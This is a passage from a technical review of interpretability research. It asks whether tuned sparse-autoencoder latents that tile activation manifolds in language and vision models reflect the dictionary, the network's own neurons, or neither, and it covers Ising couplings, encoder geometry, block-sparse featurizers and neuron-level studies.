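Here $f_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its decoder direction, and $k_{\mathcal{M}}$ is the dimension of the surrounding space. For a circle, $k_{\mathcal{M}}$ is 2 because the circle lies in a plane, even though one number specifies a point on it. The latents in $S$ then work like axes, and their activations change smoothly as the point moves.

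Both forms of tiling use more latents than this. In shattering, where the latents hardly overlap, their number grows with the size of the manifold, regardless of the dimension of the surrounding space. In dilution, where they overlap heavily, every region has more latents than necessary, and the total is often ten times $k_{\mathcal{M}}$ or more.

The definition of capture is a little too strict for most SAEs. Activations can't be negative after a ReLU, so two latents can only reach points in the wedge between their two directions. Covering a circle centred on the origin takes at least three latents, and the tidiest solution uses four. The lack of negative activations could therefore explain why an SAE uses twice as many latents as the definition allows, but not ten times as many.

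### The same manifolds at different sparsities

To see when each regime occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built 48 manifolds, six versions each of eight shapes: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They rescaled the manifolds to the same average size and placed each at a random orientation in a 128-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these activations, varying only $k$, the number of latents allowed to be active, from 3 to 25.

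They scored the SAEs with a restricted $R^2$. For a given manifold, they picked the decoder direction that explained most of the manifold's variance, removed its contribution, picked the next, and so on until they had $n$ latents. They set all other activations to zero and decoded. If $\mathbf{m}$ is the manifold's true contribution to an activation, $\bar{\mathbf{m}}$ its average and $\hat{\mathbf{m}}^{(n)}$ the restricted reconstruction, the score is

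$$R^2(n) = 1 - \frac{\sum\|\mathbf{m}-\hat{\mathbf{m}}^{(n)}\|^2}{\sum\|\mathbf{m}-\bar{\mathbf{m}}\|^2}.$$

A score near 1 when $n$ equals $k_{\mathcal{M}}$ means that the dictionary has captured the manifold.

As $k$ increased, the SAEs went from shattering to capture and then to dilution. The manifolds and the dictionary size stayed the same, so the difference came from $k$, which the experimenters chose. This is the clearest evidence for the view that the tiles come from the dictionary. Someone who saw the latents at only one value of $k$ might have mistaken the regime for a property of the data.

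The boundaries between the regimes are less clear. The restricted $R^2$ was highest near $k=4$, but the latents formed the cleanest groups, one per manifold, when $k$ was between about 8 and 16. The higher range is more consistent with the number of dimensions needed. Four manifolds are present at once, and the eight types of shape need 2.6 dimensions on average, so giving each manifold its full set of axes would take about ten active latents. With $k=4$, each manifold gets only about one active latent, too few to act as axes for a circle. The shattering at the lowest values of $k$ was also messier than the definition suggests, because single latents were active for several unrelated manifolds.

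### Real SAEs dilute

For a test on a language model, Bhalla and colleagues trained 25 SAEs on the residual stream at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of text. Each SAE had either 32,768 or 65,536 latents. The SAEs covered five architectures: standard ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, and the TopK variants BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of inputs rather than to each input, and Matryoshka trains nested groups of latents within one dictionary. The main analysis kept only the 16 SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations.

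The manifolds came from short prompts in which one quantity varied, and from existing texts that differed in formality, length or political slant. For temperature, the prompt was "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside", with 150 different numbers. Other prompts varied a person's age, a year, the time and day of the week, or the code for a colour.

No compact group of latents accounted for the manifolds. The restricted $R^2$ kept rising as Bhalla and colleagues added latents, and it levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the dimension of each manifold's space. Single latents were still clearly selective. When the researchers plotted the ten most important latents of each SAE against the year, they found smooth, overlapping tuning curves, including some that repeat every ten years. They conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime, where latents are localized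 but overlapping and redundant.

The curve of $R^2$ against the number of latents is an average over manifolds and architectures, so it could hide a few manifolds that some SAE captures well. The prompts may also make the dilution look greater than it is. The temperature prompts are identical except for the number, so a latent that responds to the digits of 72 in any context would help reconstruct the point for 72 on the temperature curve. It would count as a redundant piece of the temperature manifold, although it may represent numbers rather than temperatures.

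Goodfire's example of temperature latents, one for cold weather and one for extreme heat, is not strong evidence for tiling either. A straight line would also produce two latents, one rising toward each end. A latent tuned to mild weather would be more convincing, since a simple threshold on a straight line can't produce one.

### Using Ising couplings to tell the regimes apart

Nobody has a list of a real model's manifolds, so it would help to recognise the regimes from the latents' activity alone. Counting how often two latents are active together is not enough. They may coincide because both are active most of the time, or because a third latent tends to be active with each of them.

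Bhalla and colleagues borrow a model from physics, where Ernst Ising used it to describe magnets. Let $s_i$ be $+1$ when latent $i$ is active and $-1$ when it is not. The Ising model gives each pattern of activity the probability

$$p(\mathbf{s}) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Bigr).$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ describes the link between latents $i$ and $j$ once the states of all the others are known. It is positive if the two tend to be active together, negative if one tends to be off when the other is on, and zero if they have no direct link.

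The signs differ between the regimes. Under capture, the same latents are active all along the manifold, so their couplings are positive. Under shattering, a latent is active only where the others are not, so the couplings are negative. Dilution gives a mixture, because latents that share a region go together while latents from distant regions exclude each other. For a group $G$ of latents, Bhalla and colleagues summarize this as the average sign over all pairs:

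$$\rho(G) = \frac{1}{\binom{|G|}{2}}\sum_{a<b}\operatorname{sign}(J_{ab}).$$

A small group with $\rho$ near $+1$ indicates capture. A large group indicates shattering if $\rho$ is near $-1$ and dilution if it is somewhere in the middle. In the Llama SAEs, the signs within groups were mixed, which is consistent with dilution.

This average depends on the number of latents as well as on how much they overlap. Take $n$ latents in a row, each with a positive coupling to its immediate neighbours and a negative one to all the rest. The average is then

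$$\rho = \frac{4}{n} - 1.$$

That is −0.33 for six latents, −0.6 for ten, and −0.9 for 40. With a cutoff of 0.5, the family of six would count as diluted and the family of ten as shattered, even though neighbours overlap in the same way in both. The count latents in Haiku roughly fit this pattern, so they lie between the two kinds of tiling. Which pairs have positive couplings is more informative than the average.

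Couplings can also show which latents belong to the same manifold. Bhalla and colleagues took three latents from each of three known manifolds (colours, days and temperature) and compared five measures of similarity. Ising couplings separated the three groups well, as did the probability that one latent is active given that another is. The cosine between decoder directions did not, although earlier researchers had used it for this purpose. This makes sense because latents at opposite ends of a curve can point in quite different directions. The test used only nine latents, but the method also worked without labels on a whole SAE, where it recovered the manifolds for temperature, colour and political slant and found a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

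Even so, Bhalla and colleagues call such grouping a workaround. Latents that respond to several things at once distort the statistics, and the groups can't be better than the tiling they come from. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried correlations and Ising-style couplings on their own SAEs for image models and report no great success.

### Every encoder assumes a shape

Besides the sparsity setting, the type of encoder in an SAE also affects the tiles. Hindupur and colleagues argue that each type can produce only regions of a certain shape, so it finds only concepts that fit that shape. They treat each nonlinearity as a search for the nearest permitted vector. ReLU replaces the encoder's output with the nearest vector that has no negative entries. TopK uses the nearest one that also has at most $k$ nonzero entries. The set of permitted vectors determines where each latent can be active.

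| Encoder | Where a latent is active | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary can separate from all others |
| TopK | In pyramids with their tips at the origin | Those that differ in direction and have the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | In patches around a learned point | Those that lie far apart |

The pyramids come from the competition between latents. In a TopK encoder without biases, latent $i$ ranks above latent $j$ when $(\mathbf{w}_i - \mathbf{w}_j)\cdot\mathbf{x} > 0$. The boundary is a hyperplane through the origin, so lengthening the input vector never changes which latent ranks higher.

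TopK requires concepts to have the same number of dimensions because $k$ is fixed. Hindupur and colleagues trained SAEs on five clusters of points with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK activated the same number of latents for all five, and explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension. The other encoders adjusted the number to the cluster, at least to some extent. The number of latents active at one point of a manifold can thus depend on the encoder as much as on the manifold.

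Bhalla and colleagues saw the same influence in Llama. They sampled points throughout the three-dimensional space that contains the days of the week, ran them through different SAEs, and coloured each point by its most active latent. All the SAEs had regions for particular days. The borders divided the space by angle in the TopK SAEs but were straight cuts in the standard ReLU SAEs. All the SAEs received the same activations, so the borders reflect the encoder.

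The days of the week are a fairly easy case for this argument. If Llama represents them as seven separate states, as Gupta and colleagues suspect, few real activations lie between one day and the next, so the data hardly constrain where the borders fall. On a curve with activations all along it, a misplaced border would increase the reconstruction error, so the encoder would have less freedom in placing the borders.

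SpaDE's encoder measures distances, which may suit a reading of latents as radial basis functions, but Bhalla and colleagues prove that dictionaries of this type have a serious problem when several features are present at once. SpaDE's activations always add up to 1, so its reconstruction is a weighted average of learned points, and each learned point has to resemble a complete activation.

Suppose every activation is the sum of a point on one circle and a point on another, both of radius 1 and in perpendicular planes. A learned point close to the data must then combine a position on each circle, so it lies at least about one unit away from either circle alone. Covering eight positions on each circle takes 64 learned points, one for every combination. An ordinary SAE needs only 16 latents, because it can add the two contributions. Language models represent many things at once, so the number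 of combinations would make a dictionary of true radial basis functions hard to use. SpaDE explained only about 62% of the variance in Llama's activations.

### Dictionaries that look for subspaces

If tiles result from fitting single directions, a dictionary that fits larger units should produce fewer of them. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Structuring Sparsity* with block-sparse featurizers, which divide the latents into small groups called blocks, for instance of three latents each. The encoder computes a vector $\mathbf{z}_g$ for each block, keeps the $k$ blocks with the longest vectors, and sets the others to zero. In a kept block, every latent can be active, and activations can be negative. The length of $\mathbf{z}_g$ indicates whether a feature is present, and its direction and length together give the position on the manifold.

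On sums of known manifolds, single blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each manifold's contribution, where the best possible score was 99%. A TopK SAE recovered about 53%, and its reconstructions of the manifolds broke into slivers. Both methods used the same data, so the slivers came from the SAE.

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, independently repeated the comparison with 64 line segments and 64 curved manifolds. They also made it fairer to the SAE by grouping its latents after training. The table shows the average share of a feature's variance that each method recovered, first when features occurred independently, then when some tended to occur together.

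| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, latents grouped afterwards | 0.60–0.65 | 0.41–0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping makes up much of the difference when features are independent, which suggests that the SAE had most of the information but in pieces.

Some manifolds were still divided between two blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. The two blocks usually held nearly perpendicular parts of the manifold rather than separate stretches of it. Every feature fit into one block in at least one of ten training runs, and the features that split varied from run to run. The division therefore came from the course of training rather than from the manifold. When the researchers changed the selection rule so that overlapping blocks had to compete, the share of manifolds recovered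 well rose from 77% to 90%.

These results support the claim that the method can produce the pieces, but they apply to blocks as well as to single latents. Finding a new feature spread over two blocks would not show that blocks are the model's units, just as finding it spread over ten latents would not show that latents are. Both artificial datasets are also sums of exactly the kind that block-sparse featurizers assume, so part of the featurizers' advantage comes from the choice of data. Fel and colleagues hypothesize that real activations have this form too. They found that blocks describe the activations of DINOv3, an image model, more compactly than single directions do, which is better evidence because DINOv3 wasn't designed to fit the method.

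### What the view concedes

Supporters of this view accept the vocabulary of neuroscience but object to treating a single latent in a population as a concept. Bhalla and colleagues call their plots tuning curves, compare the latents to place cells and orientation-tuned cells, and say that the latents' joint activity encodes position on the manifold. In their account, only the whole group has a geometric meaning. They report that SAEs with quite different latents cover closely matching manifolds, and that the model's output changes smoothly when they steer it along the manifold.

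They also concede that the tiles are not false. If an SAE reconstructs every activation to within an error $\varepsilon$, the distance between any two reconstructions differs from the true distance by at most $2\varepsilon$:

$$\bigl|\,\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\hat{\mathbf{y}}\| - \|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y}\|\,\bigr| \le 2\varepsilon.$$

The curve keeps its shape, with neighbouring values close together and distant values apart. Fel, Kowal and Byun write in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that SAEs "don't lose manifold geometry so much as fragment it".

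This reassurance depends on how well the SAE reconstructs the manifold in question. An SAE could explain 85% of the variance and pass, yet completely miss a manifold that accounts for 2% of the variance. It is safer to measure the error on each manifold separately, as the restricted $R^2$ does.

Where the reconstruction is good, proponents of this view agree with Gurnee and colleagues that the latents and the curve contain nearly the same information. The two groups disagree about whether the latents are a true but overlong description or only fragments of what is worth describing.

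The circle experiment is compatible with either conclusion. Each of the 24 latents gives correct information about where a point lies, even though nothing in the data corresponds to it. A tile can therefore come entirely from the dictionary and still be accurate. But its tuning curve is then no evidence that the model contains a unit tuned the same way. Finding such a unit requires looking in the model itself.

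## The view that tuning belongs to the network's own neurons

A language model computes the activations of its MLP neurons every time it runs. If one of them responds most strongly about 45 characters into a line, that tuning is a fact about the model, regardless of any dictionary later fitted to it. When latents tile a bare circle, by contrast, the tiles exist only because someone trained a dictionary. Proponents of this view therefore look for tuned units among the neurons and treat tuned latents as more or less accurate copies of them.

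### Axes that the network cannot rotate

If an engineer applied the same rotation to every vector in the residual stream and adjusted each layer's weights and normalisation steps to match, the model would produce exactly the same text. The design of the residual stream therefore doesn't favour one set of directions over another.

An MLP's hidden layer is different because it applies a nonlinearity to each neuron separately. For two neurons with inputs $(1, -1)$, ReLU gives $(1, 0)$. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. The result therefore depends on which directions the neurons lie along. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, call this a privileged basis, the term Olah used when he left open whether a curve has one. They note that the neurons' activations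 have a privileged basis but the MLP's output, which mixes those activations, does not.

Most current models use gated neurons, which multiply two dot products. With $\mathbf{w}_g$ and $\mathbf{w}_u$ as the neuron's gate and up directions, its activation is

$$a = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_g\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w}_u\cdot\mathbf{x}),$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth relative of ReLU. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, find that the two directions are roughly perpendicular in the models they surveyed. Let the input move around a circle of radius $r$ in the plane of the two directions, at an angle $\theta$ from the gate direction. If $\sigma$ is simply ReLU, then

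$$a = \frac{r^2}{2}\sin 2\theta \quad\text{for } -90° < \theta < 90°,$$

and zero elsewhere. The neuron has a positive peak at 45 degrees and a negative one at −45 degrees, each in a field 90 degrees wide. One gated neuron thus has two tuning curves, and Shabalin and Piotrowski count its positive and negative activations as separate features for a similar reason. In this idealised case a longer input makes the peaks higher without making the fields wider, unlike the field of a latent with a fixed threshold. Real inputs contain much else, and anything that adds a constant to either dot product will change the widths.

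A neuron gets its tuning curve in much the same way as a latent, from a bend in the activations and a nonlinearity, so the curve alone is no better evidence of purpose for a neuron than for a latent. But the model itself uses the neuron's activation, multiplying it by a fixed vector and adding the result to the residual stream. This is why Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a steering vector that switches on in certain contexts.

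If $a_i(c)$ is neuron $i$'s activation at a count of $c$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ is its fixed vector, a family of tuned neurons adds

$$\sum_i a_i(c)\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

to the residual stream. This has the same form as the sum of latents that approximates the count curve in Haiku. Tuned neurons can therefore write a smooth curve, and an SAE trained on the residual stream could tile that curve with latents whose peaks lie somewhere else entirely.

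### Curve detectors in an image classifier

The best-studied family of tuned artificial neurons is in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Nobody trained it to detect curves, but Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, found ten neurons in layer 3b that respond to them, each preferring a different orientation. When the researchers rotated natural images, each neuron's response formed a roughly Gaussian bump around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron's response faded, another's rose.

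Photographs aren't labelled with the radius of the curves in them, so the researchers also drew their own curves. This let them vary orientation and curvature separately, as experimenters do with animals. The best drawings raised a neuron's activation as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Tighter curves excited a neuron over a wider range of orientations, as expected, since a tighter arc contains more orientations and a full circle contains all of them. The width of these orientation tuning curves therefore depends on curvature. The tuning curves look smooth on average, but barely visible changes to a drawing sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations.

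A neuron that fires on curves might be responding to something else that often appears with them. For one of the ten neurons, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing the activations. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's expected activation over the dataset. The remaining 45% is substantial, though some of the patches he had marked as unrelated turned out to contain faint curves. Drawings of sharp angles excited the neuron less the further they were from a rounded arc.

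Researchers can also check neurons in a way they cannot check latents, because the network has actual weights leading into each neuron. Before the ReLU, the input to a 3b neuron is a weighted sum of activations in the layer below, so researchers can read off which earlier neurons excite or inhibit it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) traced how the network builds curve detectors out of lines and edges. They then set the weights of a small network by hand, following the same plan. Its curve neurons responded much like the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. It is hard to think of better evidence that a description of tuned units matches the network's own mechanism, and nobody has done anything comparable for the count latents in a language model.

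The ten neurons' preferred orientations are spread unevenly around the circle, with two large gaps and a few small ones. Neurons that respond to curves in two different orientations help to fill these gaps. In 2024 Liv Gorton trained SAEs on InceptionV1's early layers and reported additional curve detectors in the gaps.

She may have completed a real family. The network could represent the missing orientations with neurons that also represent something else, and an SAE could separate the two. But the joint activity of ten neurons with overlapping tuning curves traces a closed curve as the orientation turns, and an SAE can place a latent anywhere along it, including between two neurons. We would therefore expect an SAE to fill the gaps in either case. It would be more informative to know whether larger SAEs keep adding curve latents with narrower ranges, and whether the weights into the next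 layer differ between the new orientations and their neighbours. Until someone shows such a difference, there is better reason to count the ten neurons as the network's units than the latents between them.

### Neurons tuned to position

Early work on language models also found neurons tuned to a graded quantity. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) ranked neurons in translation networks by several measures of importance and found that many of the top ones tracked position in the sentence. It tested this by measuring how much knowing the position reduced a neuron's variance. Information about the current word was often spread over more neurons, perhaps because a word has many properties while a position is a single number.

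*Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) looked for positional neurons in larger models after noticing some that never fired except at the first few tokens. It treated each neuron as on or off and computed the mutual information between that state and the token's position. If $p_t$ is how often the neuron fires at position $t$, $p$ is how often it fires overall, and there are $T$ positions, the mutual information is

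$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[p_t\log\frac{p_t}{p} + (1-p_t)\log\frac{1-p_t}{1-p}\right].$$

Neurons with a score above 0.05 counted as positional. Some were always active within a certain range of positions, whatever the text was about, and that range is their receptive field.

However, the score can't distinguish a narrow field from a broad one. With natural logarithms, a neuron that always fires in 1% of positions and never elsewhere scores 0.056. One that fires on 34% of tokens in the first half of the text and 66% in the second scores 0.052. A list of positional neurons could include both, but only the first looks like a member of a tuned family. Position in the text is also easier for many models to obtain than the number of characters since a line break, because they receive it with their input and don't have to compute it.

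### Whether neurons are readable at all

Researchers turned to dictionaries because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If most neurons were like that, a few with clear tuning curves would be of little help in understanding the network. In 2026 several groups argued that the problem had been overstated.

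Arora and colleagues compared circuits, small sets of units that are enough to produce a behaviour. Their main task was choosing between singular and plural verbs in Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced the activations of all units outside a circuit $C$ with averages and measured the model's preference $m$ for the correct verb. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C)] - \mathbb{E}[m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M)] - \mathbb{E}[m(\varnothing)]},$$

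where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit averaged. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output as "neurons". Using the activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method of choosing units, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores, and SAE latents no longer had an advantage.

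They also traced how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 important neurons they picked 23 with clear descriptions, which fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the Texas group produced capitals of other states. Because they picked the neurons by hand, the groups describe only part of the circuit.

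Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) made a much broader claim. Counting positive and negative activations separately, he estimated that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He also retrained InceptionV1 with modern architectural improvements and reported that nearly every neuron in its last layer became easy to interpret. He acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing. The second choice is difficult for a tuned neuron, which could be described as having one job (line position) or several (42 characters, 43 characters, and so on).

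In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used these descriptions to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

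Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and promotes the word "John" for both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

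The main counter-evidence so far concerns the number of neurons needed. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) used the 2.9% rise in loss as a fixed limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token to stay within it. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so the number needed per token rose in every family of dense models (those without mixture-of-experts layers).

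| Family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The same study found that Tigges and colleagues' figure of 7.8% for the share of neurons they kept excludes an expert that is always switched on. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the models sort tokens between experts.

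Individual neurons could still be easy to read, since a model could use 286,000 neurons on a token and each could have one clear job. But a complete account of a single prediction would be enormous, and we can't infer much from the 200 neurons in a verb circuit about how many neurons a model needs for ordinary text.

### Strong activations and graded quantities

Nearly all of this evidence concerns things that are either present or absent, such as a plural subject or the state of Texas, so extending it to character counts is risky.

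One reason is that these studies concentrate on strong activations. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A coarse code also depends on moderate activations, because units on the slopes of their tuning curves provide much of the information that distinguishes neighbouring values. Few tokens in ordinary text depend on an exact count, so the average loss would barely rise if a count were off by one or two. A small rise in loss therefore doesn't show that weak activations are unimportant for quantities like this.

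A neuron's output can also be hard to interpret. People can read the output of a neuron that promotes "John" as a word, but if a neuron pushes the residual stream toward "about 45 characters so far", its output probably doesn't correspond to a word and would make sense only in relation to the rest of the curve.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, attention heads with staggered response ranges build the character count, so the curve could be in the residual stream before any tuned neuron contributes to it.

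Arithmetic provides better evidence for this view. Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, whose responses repeat at regular intervals along the number line. Shabalin and Piotrowski found latents in public transcoders that match these neurons. Removing those latents' contributions cut the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. So a language model can rely on a small group of neurons to handle a graded quantity, at least when it has to calculate with that quantity.

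### Matching line-position latents to neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski also ran the most direct test yet of whether tuned latents are copies of tuned neurons. They used transcoders, whose latents read the same input as the MLP's neurons and write to the same output. They call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. In the later half of Gemma 3 4B, only about 7% of one transcoder's latents were neuron features, but they made up 53% of all latent activations.

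The researchers tested how faithful the latents were by comparing how the transcoder and the real MLP respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3 in one late layer. Its neuron features alone scored about the same, while the remaining features scored about 0.05. If tuned latents are mostly neuron features, this result is a reason to take their tuning seriously.

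For line position, they wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* to widths between 30 and 80 characters and computed a tuning curve for every neuron and latent in Gemma 3 4B. Of the eight cleanest single-peaked latents in layer 20, seven each had a tuning curve that followed a single neuron's. The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.98, so some of the matches are loose. For one of the seven, the curves were similar but the weights were not.

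The eighth latent had a broad peak, and 462 neurons had tuning curves that correlated with the latent's at more than 0.7, but none had matching weights. One layer has 20,480 neuron sides to search, counting positive and negative sides separately, so it is easy to find a similar tuning curve, and a match means much more if the weights also agree.

The result is weaker across all 34 layers, where only 27 of the 142 latents with a single peak were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider their filter too loose because it accepts any single bump, however blunt, so the share among properly tuned latents may be higher. The matches begin at layer 18, where the average activations first trace a clear spiral and where T-Tech's linear probe worked best on the same model.

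The copying isn't one to one. One neuron in layer 20 has a latent that follows its positive tuning curve and another that follows its negative one, as expected from a gated neuron's two fields. A third latent roughly follows the positive curve, but its weights match the neuron's poorly. A neuron in layer 21 has two latents that match its weights, with peaks shifted slightly from the neuron's. Someone looking only at the dictionary would count this single tuned unit in the MLP as two neighbouring tiles.

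These results favour the neuron view for the cleanest latents in one layer of one model. They don't carry over directly to the ten latents in Haiku, which come from a crosscoder trained on the residual stream. A transcoder is trained to imitate neurons, so it isn't surprising that its latents match them. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test residual-stream SAEs. It is also unclear how much Gemma relies on its tuned neurons. Removing them only slightly reduced its accuracy at predicting line breaks, and the curve's subspace had a stronger effect on the predictions in the first few layers, well before the matched neurons.

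### What a fuller test would need

A fuller test would use text in which character count and line width vary independently, with one half for selecting tuned neurons and the other for measuring them. It would also need a baseline for how many tuned neurons to expect by chance. A researcher could draw random gate and up directions that overlap with the count subspace as much as the real neurons' directions do, run the model's activations through them, and count the clean peaks. If random directions produced as many peaks as the real ones, the curve's bend would be enough to explain the tuning, and the neurons' axes would have no special relation to the count.

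Next, when the true count is 45, the researcher could set every neuron in the family to its average activation at 55 and leave the rest of the network alone. If the model gets its count from these neurons, it should then break the line as if the line had ten more characters. Changing the same number of untuned neurons by the same amount should not have this effect.

Changing single neurons would test a sharper prediction. If the model uses the family as a population, then near the limit of a line, small changes to neurons on the slopes of their tuning curves should move the decision more than equal changes to a neuron at its peak. If the model uses only its most active neuron, changes to the neuron at its peak should move the decision more.

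Attention heads need the same test. If shifting the heads' output moves the line break and shifting the neurons does not, the neurons are responding to a count represented elsewhere in the model. That would be evidence against the view that the tuning belongs to neurons, but it wouldn't make the latents any more real, because the curve in the heads' output would still have no built-in axes.

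## Whether the data or the dictionary fixes the tuning curves

A curve with no built-in axes has no tuning curves until someone chooses axes, and training a dictionary is one way to choose them. The curve's shape doesn't determine which axes to choose, because many sets of axes fit it equally well. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) makes this point about neurons, and it applies just as well to latents.

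### The same distances from different tuning curves

Let $\mathbf{r}(s)$ be the list of a population's activities when the value is $s$. Kriegeskorte and Wei describe the population's geometry by the distances between its responses to every pair of values. A rotation $Q$ leaves all of these distances unchanged:

$$\|Q\mathbf{r}(s) - Q\mathbf{r}(t)\| = \|\mathbf{r}(s) - \mathbf{r}(t)\|.$$

But after the rotation, each unit's activity is a weighted sum of the old activities, so its tuning curve can look very different. The table shows two units that respond to a character count, before and after a 45-degree rotation.

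| Character count | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Unit 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unit 1, rotated | 0.49 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.49 |
| Unit 2, rotated | −0.35 | −0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The original units have overlapping bumps with peaks at 40 and 50. In the rotated pair, one unit has a broad hump and the other's response climbs steadily from negative to positive. The distance between the responses to 30 and 40 is 0.64 for both pairs, and the other distances match too.

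Measuring how well the population distinguishes values doesn't help either. If the noise is equally large in every direction, with a variance of 1, the Fisher information is

$$J(s) = \|\mathbf{r}'(s)\|^2,$$

which a rotation also leaves unchanged. Kriegeskorte and Wei show that the same holds for the mutual information between the value and the response. The two pairs of units differ only in how they divide the information between them.

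Something similar happens in mice. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* reports that the spatial tuning of single cells changed from session to session. The researchers also divided the animals' surroundings into 36 positions and correlated the whole population's activity at each pair of positions. The resulting pattern of similarities hardly changed, with an average correlation between sessions of 0.957, compared with 0.210 when they shuffled the positions. A mouse can evidently keep nearly the same geometry while its tuning curves change, though the changes need not have been exact rotations.

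### What non-negative activity rules out

One of the rotated units has negative values, which are impossible for a firing rate or for a latent after ReLU. Requiring nonnegative values rules out most rotations, but not all. Plotted as points in a plane, the four original responses lie at angles between 9.5 and 80.5 degrees, so they can turn by up to 9.5 degrees in either direction before any activity becomes negative.

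A penalty on total activity narrows the choice further, to the two ends of this range, where the activities add up to 4.54 instead of 4.6. These ends are mirror images with the same total, so even this small example has two equally good answers.

Sengupta, Tepper and colleagues, in *Manifold-tiling Localized Receptive Fields are Optimal in Similarity-preserving Neural Networks* (2018), proved a more general result. They studied networks whose outputs can't be negative and should be about as similar to one another as the inputs are. A simple objective of this kind is

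$$\min_{\mathbf{y}\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,t}\bigl(\mathbf{x}_s\cdot\mathbf{x}_t - \mathbf{y}_s\cdot\mathbf{y}_t\bigr)^2,$$

where $\mathbf{x}_s$ is the input for value $s$ and $\mathbf{y}_s$ is the output. For data on symmetric manifolds, such as circles, they proved that the best solutions have localized receptive fields.

On a circle, for example, the reason is that two points on opposite sides have a negative dot product, which non-negative outputs can't match. The closest they can get is zero, which requires that no unit be active at both points. So a unit that responds on one side has to be inactive on the other. If outputs could be negative, the objective wouldn't favor this pattern, because it depends only on dot products and any rotation of a solution would be just as good.

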